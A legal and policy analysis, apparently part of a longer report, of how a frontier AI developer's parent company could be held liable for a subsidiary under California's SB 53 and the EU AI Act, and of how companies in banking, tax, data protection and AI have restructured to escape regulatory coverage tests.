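Even a strict release licence of this kind would not cover a model that S never offers to Americans. Congress could make P's licence for its own products depend on safety tests of every model in P's corporate group, including those that only S uses. P would then risk its American business if S refused to cooperate. The rule would have to define the group to include direct subsidiaries, and it would stop working once P no longer controlled S.

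## When a parent company answers for its subsidiary

Congress could make a parent company's licence depend on what its subsidiary does, but under California's SB 53, only the developer that broke the law faces penalties. If that developer is a subsidiary with no money, the state's Attorney General would have to rely on general company law to collect from the parent, because SB 53 contains no rule on parent companies.

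### The default rule

A parent company is not liable for what its subsidiary does, even if it owns every share and appoints every director. The US Supreme Court restated this rule in United States v. Bestfoods (1998). The rule lets investors risk a fixed sum on a venture without risking everything else they own. A company may therefore set up a subsidiary just to limit its losses.

SB 53's affiliate test counts P's revenue but does not make P responsible for S's penalties.

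The rule has exceptions, and Bestfoods held that they remain in force when a statute does not mention them. SB 53 is more explicit and provides, in the text AGORA reproduces, that it does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law".

### Veil piercing

When a court pierces the corporate veil, it disregards the separation between a company and its owner and makes the owner pay the company's debts. California courts do this only if both the parent and subsidiary have such a unity of interest and ownership that they no longer have separate personalities, and it would be unjust to treat the conduct as the subsidiary's alone.

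Courts have judged unity of interest by a list of factors since Associated Vendors v. Oakland Meat (1962). They ask whether the companies mix their money, share offices and managers, skip formalities such as board meetings, or deal with each other on terms that no outsider would accept. They also ask whether the owner gave the company enough capital for the risks of its business. No single factor decides the case, and many healthy corporate groups share offices and managers. The state's best evidence against P would probably be financial. If S runs up $300 million a year in computing bills with $40,000 in the bank, and P pays each bill as it arrives, S hardly looks like a separate business.

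Injustice is harder to prove. In Sonora Diamond v. Superior Court (2000), a California appeal court explained that the doctrine requires something like bad faith, not just a creditor's failure to collect. The Attorney General would have to show, for example, that P kept S underfunded so that it could not pay penalties.

P might reply that it only arranged its business to limit its liability, which is lawful. The state could cite Anderson v. Abbott (1944), on which Bestfoods relies. Shareholders of a failed national bank then had to contribute extra towards its debts. When a holding company that owned the shares of one such bank could not pay, the Supreme Court made the holding company's own shareholders pay, without finding any fraud. It reasoned that the structure would otherwise defeat Congress's policy. But the Court divided 5–4, and Congress had already placed that liability on bank shareholders,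 whereas the California legislature has placed none on the shareholders of AI developers.

The choice of law is also uncertain. American courts often use the law of the place where a company is incorporated to decide whether its shareholders are liable, so P could argue for Singapore's rules. Under a federal licensing statute, a court would have to choose between state rules and a uniform federal one, a choice that Bestfoods left open.

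### Direct liability for the parent's own acts

A parent can also be liable for its own actions. *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) distinguishes this direct liability from the derivative liability that follows veil piercing.

Bestfoods concerned a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. In 1965 CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, created a wholly owned subsidiary, Ott, to buy the plant. Ott polluted the site, CPC sold it in 1972, and the next owner went bankrupt. Officials found thousands of leaking drums and planned a cleanup costing tens of millions of dollars. The federal government sued CPC under CERCLA, a statute that makes anyone who operates a polluting facility liable for the cleanup.

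The trial court held CPC liable largely because it owned all of Ott and had filled Ott's board and senior posts with its own officials. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning, holding that the trial court should have asked whether CPC ran the plant, not whether it ran the subsidiary. The justices sent the case back for more fact-finding, mainly because of G.R.D. Williams, CPC's environmental affairs director. Williams had no position at Ott, yet the trial court had found that he issued directives on Ott's answers to regulators.

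SB 53's definition similarly covers any person who has trained a frontier model, whatever that person's relationship to S. The table applies the reasoning of Bestfoods to a training run instead of a plant.

| What happens | Likely result |
|---|---|
| P monitors S's results and approves its yearly budget | Ordinary oversight; P has not trained the model |
| P sets a general security policy for the whole group | Ordinary oversight |
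| A scientist with posts at both companies runs the training | A court presumes that she acts for S |
| P's engineer, who has no post at S, chooses the data and orders restarts | Strong evidence that P trained the model |
| P's lawyer, who has no post at S, decides what S tells regulators | Weak evidence that P trained the model |

The lawyer's role resembles Williams's but would help the state less, because the Court interpreted "operating" a plant to include decisions about complying with environmental rules, whereas training a model does not naturally include preparing legal filings.

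P could also use the budget example to argue that paying for the training did not amount to "initiating" it. However, approving a yearly budget is different from approving a particular run, and "initiate" describes a funding decision better than "operate" does.

Good corporate records would not protect P from direct liability. The Court quoted an example of a parent that supervises its subsidiary's waste disposal every day and should be liable even though it funds the subsidiary properly and observes every formality.

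P's better defence is to give its engineers jobs at S, so that courts presume they act for S. The state could rebut the presumption with evidence that they followed specific orders from P. The presumption also weakens when someone with posts at both companies acts plainly against the subsidiary's interests and for the parent's benefit. If S's managers gave P a valuable model for free, the state could argue that they were acting for P.

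A California court need not follow Bestfoods, which interpreted a federal statute. But the principle that a company is liable for its own acts extends beyond pollution law. If P trained the model using enough computing power to qualify as a frontier developer, it has duties of its own.

### Agency

An agent acts on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. If a subsidiary trained the model as its parent's agent, the parent is responsible for the work even though the subsidiary remains a separate company. Ownership alone does not make the subsidiary an agent. In Sonora Diamond, the court required proof that the parent had gone beyond setting general policy and had in effect taken over the subsidiary's daily operations.

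That makes agency hard to distinguish from direct liability when P owns S. Agency is more useful when P has no ownership stake, because a company can be its customer's agent. If the spun-out company N agrees only to deliver a finished model that meets P's specification, N is an ordinary supplier. If the contract lets P's staff direct each stage of the training, N may be P's agent. A spin-out that ends common control for the revenue test could therefore leave P responsible for N's training.

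### Debts that follow the business

Suppose P owes California $3 million in penalties when it transfers its training business to N. P still owes the money afterwards, so the transfer matters only if P can no longer pay.

A company that buys another's assets does not normally take on the seller's debts. In Ray v. Alad (1977), the California Supreme Court set out the usual exceptions. The buyer is liable for the debts if it agreed to take them on, if the sale was in effect a merger, if the buyer is merely a continuation of the seller, or if the parties fraudulently used the sale to escape the debts.

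If P's shareholders receive N's shares, the same managers stay in charge, and N pays P nothing, the state could argue that N is a continuation of P. Its case would be much weaker if unconnected investors paid P a fair price, since P would then have the money to pay its own penalties.

N could inherit P's $3 million debt without inheriting P's status as a company that "has trained" a frontier model. A formal merger might transfer that status too, because the surviving company normally takes over the legal position of the company it absorbs.

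### The single undertaking in EU competition law

EU competition law makes it much easier to hold a parent liable. The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Akzo Nobel & Ors v Commission* (2009), about a cartel in choline chloride, a vitamin used in animal feed. The Commission fined five companies in the Akzo Nobel group €20.99 million jointly and severally, so it could collect the whole amount from any of them. One of the five was the group's ultimate parent, which had not taken part in the cartel.

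The Court upheld the decision because competition law applies to "undertakings", which are economic units that may consist of several companies. If a parent owns all of a subsidiary, the Commission may presume that the parent exercises decisive influence over it unless the parent proves that the subsidiary acts independently. Akzo Nobel argued that only the subsidiary's market conduct, such as its pricing, should matter, but the Court considered all the economic, organizational and legal links between the companies. In a press release on another cartel case, the Court of Justice of the European Union says the presumption covers parents that own "all or almost all" of a subsidiary.

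The Commission had also fined a subsidiary that Akzo Nobel created in June 1999, eight months after the cartel ended, because that subsidiary had taken over most of its parent's choline chloride business. Moving the business into a new company therefore did not protect the group from a fine.

Constantine Cannon's *A Warning For Corporate Parents In The EU's Akzo Nobel Case* calls the ruling directly contrary to a fundamental principle of American law. In California, the state must prove why a parent company should pay for its subsidiary, whereas the Akzo Nobel presumption would require the parent to prove why it shouldn't. If the parent owned only 40% of a company, the European Commission couldn't rely on the presumption and would have to prove the parent's influence with other evidence.

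### Whether the doctrine applies to the AI Act

Article 101, which covers fines for model providers, does not mention undertakings. P could argue that the legislature left them out deliberately, since Article 99, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*, bases other fines on turnover "if the offender is an undertaking".

The supervision rule adopted in July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 75*) supports P's argument because it treats companies in one undertaking as separate providers. Recital 31 (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*) lists coherence, clarity and effectiveness as the aims of the change and does not mention liability.

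Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission may fine "a specific provider" for that provider's own conduct. The provider can respond to the preliminary findings, but the regulation has no procedure for a parent that the Commission wants to hold jointly liable.

The Commission could reply that Article 101 requires fines to be effective and dissuasive, which a fine on an empty subsidiary is not. It could also cite ILVA (2025), a data protection case in which the Court of Justice used the competition-law meaning of "undertaking". The case concerned a Danish furniture retailer belonging to a larger group (Pingen 2025, *ECJ*), and the Court did not ask whether the rest of the group was involved (Slaughter and May, *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups*).

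But under ILVA, as Ropes & Gray's *What the European Court of Justice's Ruling on Parental Liability* describes the judgment, the group's turnover sets the maximum fine on the company that broke the rules. A higher maximum for S would not oblige P to pay the fine. The recitals of the data protection law also refer expressly to the competition-law meaning of "undertaking", while Article 101 of the AI Act contains no such reference.

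A pending case may provide a closer comparison. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also places duties on providers, and in December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under it, €120 million, over the social network X. Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports that the fine targeted Elon Musk and xAI Holdings as well as X. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists the separate court actions they have brought. In EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), X.AI Holdings asks the court to annul the decision at least "insofar as it is addressed to the applicant".

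If the court accepts that the Commission could fine the owners of a platform's provider, the Commission will have a strong precedent for fining the owners of model providers. Although the Commission named the owners, Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reports that the Commission did not base the fine on the revenues of Musk's wider business empire.

Under the current wording, P has the better argument that it need not pay S's fine merely because it owns S. In many cases this won't help P, because a company that has someone else develop a model and sells it under its own name is itself the provider. Parent liability would matter most if the subsidiary really was the provider but could not pay the fine.

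Even then, the Commission would have a remedy besides fines. In urgent cases, if it makes a preliminary finding that a provider has broken the Act, the implementing regulation lets it keep the provider's model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine.

### When no company has broken the law

Veil piercing and successor liability transfer an existing debt to another company, so they have no effect if no debt exists. If N is independent and earns $300 million a year, it need not publish a safety framework, so the Attorney General cannot make P pay for N's failure to publish one. P would also owe nothing for S's conduct if S trained and used a model only in Singapore and a court decided that SB 53 did not apply there. In the EU, treating P and S as a single undertaking would not create an infringement if neither had placed the model on the market.

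Direct liability and agency can sometimes reach further than veil piercing because they affect who counts as having trained the model. Suppose a parent P and its subsidiary S split a training run of 1.2×10^26 operations so that neither reaches SB 53's threshold alone. If S did its part as P's agent, P arguably used all the computing power and had the duties of a frontier developer. A court could try to reach the same result by piercing the veil and adding the two amounts, but it would be using a rule about who pays to decide whether anyone had a duty.

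### How far liberal construction helps

SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally, which would help the state when a word has more than one reasonable meaning. In People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court (1996), California's Attorney General sued faucet makers under a law against discharging toxic chemicals into a "source of drinking water". The makers argued for a narrow reading because the law imposed civil penalties. The California Supreme Court read the law broadly because it protected the public, and held that it could cover lead from faucets. The same approach would support the wider meaning of "initiated".

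In Meyer v. Sprint Spectrum (2009), the court limited liberal construction to readings that a statute's words can reasonably support. Customers had sued a telephone company over contract terms it had never enforced against them. The consumer law they relied on also called for liberal construction, but it required some damage, and the court held that they had suffered none. Under that limit, "a person who has trained" a model cannot reasonably be read to include a person who only owns the company that trained it.

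Not all the purposes in SB 53's findings favour the state, since the legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. The parent company could also point out that the vetoed SB 1047 specified when courts should disregard corporate formalities, whereas SB 53 does not.

The instruction applies to the Act's wording, not to the general law on veil piercing. A court might still consider the Act's purposes when deciding whether it would be unjust to let P avoid liability.

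### A subsidiary with no assets

Suppose a subsidiary, S, trains a frontier model and runs it for its parent P's customers in California. S publishes no safety framework or transparency report and fails to report a critical safety incident. It owes up to $3 million for the three violations but has only $40,000. P has never trained a qualifying model before. P's head of training, who has no post at S, chose the data, ordered two restarts and approved the finished model. S's four employees followed her instructions.

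The Attorney General can sue S and win, but would collect only $40,000. A claim that P is itself a frontier developer is more promising. P trained the model through its own employee, using computing power it paid for. P's revenue makes it a large developer, and it did not publish the documents or report the incident either. It could owe up to $3 million for its own violations, regardless of what S can afford. Agency would support the same claim, because S's employees worked under P's daily direction.

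P would probably say that its head of training only gave advice. Computer logs could show who started and stopped the run, and messages could show whether S's staff were free to disagree. S's employees could also testify.

The state could fall back on veil piercing to collect the rest of S's penalty. S's tiny bank balance is good evidence of unity of interest. The claim of injustice would be strong if P's managers had written that an empty subsidiary would make the penalties uncollectable, but uncertain without such a record.

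P could improve its position by having S employ the head of training and by giving S $10 million in capital. The court would then presume that she worked for S, and the veil-piercing claim would probably fail. But the state could collect its $3 million from S, if S still had the money. Since $10 million is little compared with the cost of a frontier training run, P gains almost nothing under SB 53 by keeping S poor.

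Larger penalties would change that calculation. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, S could owe $900 million for ignoring an emergency order for 90 days. P would then save a great deal by leaving S without assets, and the penalty would deter the group only if the government could collect it from P.

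## How companies restructured under other laws

A large penalty gives P's group a reason to restructure, but the group would also consider the cost of restructuring. Banks and internet companies have weighed the same tradeoff under laws with similar coverage tests, and several moved outside a law's scope by changing little more than documents.

### Swaps and the parent's guarantee

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, for example a fixed interest rate for a variable one. Swaps helped bring down large financial companies in 2008, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set new rules for reporting and trading them. The rules applied to business abroad only if it had a "direct and significant" connection with, or effect on, American commerce. The regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), had to turn that phrase into a test that banks could apply to individual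 trades.

American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury* explains that, under 2013 US guidance on swaps, foreign affiliates faced less scrutiny if their American parent did not guarantee their debts. Using the guarantee as the test looked sensible because parents then guaranteed almost every swap, but banks had adopted that practice when no regulation depended on it.

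*U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015) describes how the largest American banks responded to a footnote in the guidance that counted only explicit promises as guarantees. They asked clients to sign new contracts without such promises. A lawyer who worked with the banks estimated that the five biggest had changed hundreds of thousands of contracts by mid-2014. Between January 2013 and August 2014, American banks' recorded monthly trading in one large market, euro interest-rate swaps between dealers, fell from over $1 trillion to $125 billion. The banks were trading as much as before, but through London affiliates that were recorded as European.

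The change cost the banks very little. Some investors disliked losing the parent's promise, but the prices clients paid hardly moved. Bank executives said they had acted because European exchanges were turning American banks away to avoid the CFTC's rules and foreign clients were threatening to leave. Their trade association also argued that removing guarantees reduced risk to the American financial system. That would be true if a parent let its affiliate fail, but Simon Johnson, an adviser to the agency that insures American bank deposits, told Levinson that in a crisis there is almost always a link back to the bank at home.

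The CFTC's chairman, Timothy Massad, proposed applying its rules to the foreign units of large American banks even without a guarantee, according to Fox Business' *CFTC Looks to Close Swaps Loophole for Large Banks*. For the rules on the collateral that parties must post, the proposed test was whether the affiliate's results appeared in the parent's consolidated accounts, according to *Double standards*. This test is harder to escape because a bank can delete a guarantee from a contract but can't normally remove a subsidiary it still controls from its accounts. The CFTC adopted that approach for collateral in 2016. It proposed a broader fix the same year but withdrew it in 2020, according to Latham & Watkins' *What to Know About the New CFTC Cross-Border Swaps Regime* (2021).

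The rule the CFTC adopted instead still defines a guarantee as "explicit recourse" to a US person, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Adopts New Cross-Border Rules for SDs and MSPs*. The rule also covers "significant risk subsidiaries", which are large foreign subsidiaries of large American companies, but not if the Federal Reserve supervises the group's holding company. The Federal Reserve supervises all five banks that removed guarantees. In *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert*, the CFTC's chairman in 2020 defended the exception, arguing that the CFTC should concentrate on risks for which no other American regulator is responsible. A dissenting commissioner objected in a statement on the CFTC's website that the rule narrowed the meaning of "guarantee" in a "legalistic manner".

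A frontier AI law would have the same weakness if it covered a foreign subsidiary only when its American parent had contracted to pay for the training. The parent could instead buy new shares in the subsidiary, which would train the same model with the same money.

The comparison has limits, because a training run is harder to move than a swap. A bank can record a trade in London while its traders sit in New York, but a training run needs chips, electricity and engineers. However, SB 53's coverage does not depend on where the computers are, so a group could put S's name on the contracts without moving anything.

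### Foreign parents and section 7874

American companies have also changed their parents to save tax. *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (Congressional Budget Office, 2017) defines a corporate inversion as a merger that makes an American company foreign for tax purposes, although its old shareholders own more than half of the combined company. In early inversions, the company often had no real merger partner and put a new parent in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands above itself. The Economic Policy Institute cites a list of 20 major corporations that inverted before 2004, including the consultancy Accenture and the drilling company Transocean. One of their main stated reasons was to pay less tax.

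Congress responded in 2004 with section 7874 of the Internal Revenue Code. According to the St. Louis Fed's *A Look at Corporate Inversions, Inside and Out*, Congress wanted to stop inversions without obstructing genuine mergers. How the section treats a deal therefore depends on how much of the new parent the old company's shareholders own.

| Old shareholders' stake in the new foreign parent | Tax treatment |
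|---|---|
| 80% or more | The parent counts as an American company |
| At least 60% but under 80% | The parent counts as foreign, but the group loses some tax benefits for ten years |
| Under 60% | The parent counts as foreign, and section 7874 imposes no penalty |

These rules do not apply if the group has substantial business in the new parent's country. H would not qualify for this exception, since P's engineers and customers are elsewhere. P's shareholders own all of H, so H would count as American and the group would save no tax.

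Companies then looked for foreign partners large enough to reduce their own shareholders' percentage of the combined company. Suppose an American company worth $85 billion merges with a foreign one worth $20 billion. The American company's shareholders receive 81% of the combined company, which therefore counts as American. If the American company first pays its shareholders a special dividend of $10 billion, it is worth $75 billion. Its shareholders then receive 79%, and the new parent counts as foreign.

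The Treasury acted against such techniques three times between 2014 and 2016. The 2014 measures added unusually large dividends from the previous three years back into the calculation, which would return the example to 81%. In April 2016, the Treasury also began disregarding shares that a foreign company had issued to buy other American companies in the previous three years. The drug company Pfizer had planned a $160 billion merger with Allergan, based in Ireland, that would have left Pfizer's shareholders with about 56% of the combined company. Allergan had grown by buying American companies, so the new calculation would have raised that figure above 60%. Pfizer abandoned the merger two days after the April change.

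The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers* (2017) finds signs in news reports and statistics that inversions declined. The thresholds probably explain only part of the decline, because Congress also cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in 2017, which made inverting less attractive.

No frontier AI law discussed here depends on where a company is incorporated, so none needs section 7874 to deal with H. A rule like section 7874 would be more useful against a spin-out. If P gives N's shares to its own shareholders, they own 100% of N, and the rule would treat N as part of P's group without anyone having to prove common control. It would not apply if P sold N to unconnected investors. A single rule would also be unlikely to last, since the Treasury had to keep writing new rules as companies found ways around the old ones. California's legislature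 removed a similar rulemaking power from SB 53 before passing it, so the state can change the definitions only by passing another law.

### Facebook's change of contracts

Until 2018, every Facebook user outside the United States and Canada had a contract with the company's Irish subsidiary. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), due to apply from 25 May of that year, covers personal data that a company handles in connection with an establishment in the EU, wherever the users live. Users in countries such as Brazil and India would therefore have gained GDPR rights through their contracts with the Irish subsidiary.

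Facebook moved them to its American company just before the law applied. Insurance Journal's *Facebook to Restrict Number of Users Protected Under EU’s New Privacy Law* (2018), a Reuters report, gives the numbers:

| Region | Facebook users, December 2017 | Contract after the change |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 239 million | American company, as before |
| Europe | 370 million | Irish company, as before |
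| Everywhere else | 1.52 billion | American company instead of the Irish one |

Facebook said that EU law required privacy notices to contain legal terms that do not exist in American law. It also promised the same privacy controls everywhere. But Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, told Reuters that the users it moved could no longer complain to the Irish regulator or sue in Irish courts, and that Facebook could handle data such as their browsing history more freely. LinkedIn made the same change and said it had only streamlined its contracts.

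The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue, or about $1.6 billion on Facebook's 2017 revenue. Moving the users meant that complaints from 1.5 billion people could no longer lead to a fine, but the maximum stayed the same because Facebook could still break the law in Europe.

Moving Facebook's 370 million European users to an American contract would have made little difference, because the GDPR also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Changing the terms therefore avoided a test based on where the company was established, but not one based on where its users were. If California covered a developer only because the company that signed its customers' contracts had an office in the state, P could move those contracts to a group company elsewhere, as Facebook did. Under the EU AI Act, P would still be responsible for a model it sold in Germany, whichever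 subsidiary signed the contract.

### Rules written to resist restructuring

Lawmakers anticipated these responses in some later laws. The EU's Digital Markets Act places duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose online services connect businesses with consumers. The Commission presumes a company is a gatekeeper if it passes certain size thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU for a single service. A company with 60 million users could try to stay below that threshold by dividing them between two apps with 30 million each.

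Article 13 of the European Union's Digital Markets Act forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" a service by contractual, commercial, technical or other means in order to avoid the thresholds for designation as a gatekeeper. The Commission may still designate a company that does this. It can also demand information as soon as it suspects such a split, without first proving one.

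A law can also prevent some circumvention by carefully defining what it regulates. Apple argued that it ran five separate app stores, one for each kind of device, and that only the iPhone store met the thresholds. The EU's General Court rejected this on 8 July 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Apple’s actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper* (2026). The court held that the stores form one service because they all connect app developers with users. As the press release describes it, the ruling rests on that common purpose and not on Article 13, the anti-circumvention rule, so the Commission did not have to show that Apple had split anything to avoid the law.

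That matters because purpose is hard to prove. The banks said they were responding to their customers, and Facebook said it was simplifying its notices. If SB 53 copied Article 13, P could say it had created N to attract investors. The clause would also help little after a genuine sale, since P and N would no longer be one business that had divided itself. It would help most where P still controlled N but had arranged shares or contracts to hide its control.

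American export controls use a simpler rule based on ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, lists foreign companies that may not receive certain American goods without a licence. Until September 2025, the restrictions did not automatically cover a listed company's subsidiaries, so it could try to buy through one that BIS had not listed. BIS then extended them to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties. BIS adds their stakes together, so the rule covers a chip buyer owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another.

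The government suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, after it had been in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the US-China trade truce. There has therefore been little time to see how companies would respond to the rule, and its suspension shows that a government may bargain away even a well-drafted test.

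A fixed percentage is easier to apply than SB 53's undefined "control", because a supplier can look up shareholdings more easily than it can find out who makes decisions. But companies can restructure to stay just below a fixed percentage. The American law that threatened to ban the video app TikTok applied if owners from China or certain other countries held at least 20%. TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, set up a majority American-owned joint venture in early 2026 and kept a stake of just under 20%. A frontier AI law could reduce this problem by presuming control at a fixed percentage and letting officials prove control at lower percentages.

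### AI companies that changed country

Manus, an AI agent developer founded in China, tried to change its nationality by moving to Singapore. It became well known in March 2025. Seasia's *Manus moves HQ to Singapore, cuts jobs in China* reports that the company later moved its headquarters and over 40 core technical staff to Singapore and laid off part of its 120-person workforce in China. Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion in December 2025.

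Manus's reported motives for moving concern American investment and trade rules. The US Treasury was examining whether a $75 million investment in Manus, led by the Californian firm Benchmark, broke new limits on funding Chinese AI. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over* notes that Manus moved almost immediately after the Treasury raised questions. *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) adds that a Singaporean company might have found it easier to get advanced Nvidia chips. Manus denied this, saying it did not develop large language models and so did not need such chips (Malay Mail, 2025). The timing of the move fits the investment explanation better.

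The move did not put Manus beyond the Chinese government's reach. China's commerce ministry announced a review on 8 January 2026, as Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports, and on 27 April the country's main economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo the sale. O’Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026) calls this the first time China had reversed a completed deal under its security rules for foreign investment. The one-sentence order referred to the Manus "project" instead of a particular company, so it did not matter where Manus was incorporated. According to Gordon, China had also barred the two founders from leaving the country.

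China was concerned about what Manus had taken with it when it moved. A commentary by the Singaporean research school RSIS (2026) explains that the value of a company like Manus may still depend on Chinese talent, research and data after it moves. The Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026) describes officials' alarm that other companies might accept China's support and then leave for the United States. In August, Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would become independent again and delete some of the data users had created since the sale. The Chinese company Tencent had been in talks to become Manus's largest shareholder, according to *AI startup Manus to go independent again as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026).

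California could not easily copy this response. China used a broad national security power and had the founders within its reach, while SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power to stop P from moving its staff or selling N. The US government's power is closer to China's, because a federal committee reviews foreign purchases of American businesses on national security grounds and the president can block them. If P sold N to investors in Singapore, the committee could review the sale even if no frontier AI law applied.

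State officials can sometimes use their authority over charities to press a developer to stay in the state. When OpenAI reorganized its commercial arm in October 2025, California's Attorney General had authority over the nonprofit that controlled it. He agreed not to oppose the plan and said he had secured OpenAI's commitment to remain in California. He would not have had this leverage over a developer that had never been a charity.

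Manus left China before California enacted SB 53, and it would have had no duties under that law anyway because it does not train large models, so it was not escaping a frontier safety law. TikTok and the fashion company Shein, which also set up headquarters in Singapore, were dealing with political scrutiny in China and the United States. Meta's decision to withhold some Llama models from the EU is a closer parallel, but Meta's complaint was mainly about data protection, and it gave up part of a market without moving the company. These cases are therefore only indirect evidence of how a developer would respond to SB 53 or a federal licence.

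### What a move would cost P

A frontier developer would find it harder to leave than Facebook did, because it would have to move valuable property and people as well as contracts. Many countries charge an exit tax on the increase in an asset's value when it leaves the country. American tax law has a similar effect when a company transfers intellectual property to a foreign affiliate. Suppose P transfers model weights and training code worth $5 billion to S and has already deducted the cost of developing them. At the federal rate of 21%, the tax could be $1.05 billion, though P might pay it over several years.

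The group could reduce this bill by having S train a new model from scratch. S would still need P's code and methods and would have to pay a market price for them, which P would report as income. A spin-out within the United States can be cheaper, because P can distribute N's shares without immediate tax if it meets several conditions. One condition is that both companies have a business with at least five years of active history, and some AI developers are too young to meet it.

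Moving staff abroad would also cost P money. Manus, a small company whose founders wanted to leave, moved about a third of its Chinese workforce. Many of P's engineers could stay in San Francisco and work for a competitor instead. P could save the money by letting them direct S's training from San Francisco, but that would weaken its claim that S trained the model.

S also needs chips, and its access to them under American export rules now depends partly on where its parent is based. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exclusion covers buyers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. S qualifies while P runs the group from San Francisco. It could lose the exclusion,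 and find it harder to build its data centre, if P's managers moved to Bermuda with H or if P sold S to investors in Singapore.

Renting chips in a third country would not always avoid the problem, because the same rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with an ultimate parent in China. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions this way. Q, the Chinese developer, would therefore gain nothing under that rule by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary. P's group faces no such restriction, but the rule shows that officials can look past a subsidiary by basing a test on the ultimate parent's headquarters.

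### What a move would save

Suppose moving P's training to S costs $150 million in relocation, taxes and lost time. P expects its next model to earn $1 billion a year, 40% of it outside the United States. The table compares the most P could lose under three rules with the most S could save, assuming a federal licence would apply only to American sales.

| Rule | P's loss if it stays | Saving if S trains and sells abroad |
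|---|---|---|
| SB 53: three violations at the maximum penalty | $3 million | $3 million |
| A 90-day review before release | $247 million in delayed sales | $99 million |
| Refusal of release | $1 billion a year in sales | $400 million a year |

Under SB 53, the move would cost 50 times what it could save, and P could avoid the penalties more cheaply by publishing the documents. P would also save some compliance costs by leaving, but a company its size would have to spend an implausible amount on reports before the move made sense. The banks removed guarantees to avoid much smaller burdens per contract because doing so cost them almost nothing.

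A licence changes the result, but less than the losses in the middle column suggest, because S could preserve only the foreign sales. One 90-day delay would not justify spending $150 million, although two might, and a single refusal would. But P can't know in advance whether officials will refuse. If they refused one model in ten, the expected saving would be $40 million a year for each model. These figures are sales, not profits, so the real savings would be smaller.

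The arrangement would cost less for a group that is already expanding abroad. If P needs a second data centre and Singapore is as good a place as any, it would have spent most of the $150 million anyway. The extra cost of having S own the next model might then be a few million dollars in legal and tax advice. P would also have an ordinary business reason for the arrangement, so officials would find it hard to prove that it chose Singapore to avoid a licence.
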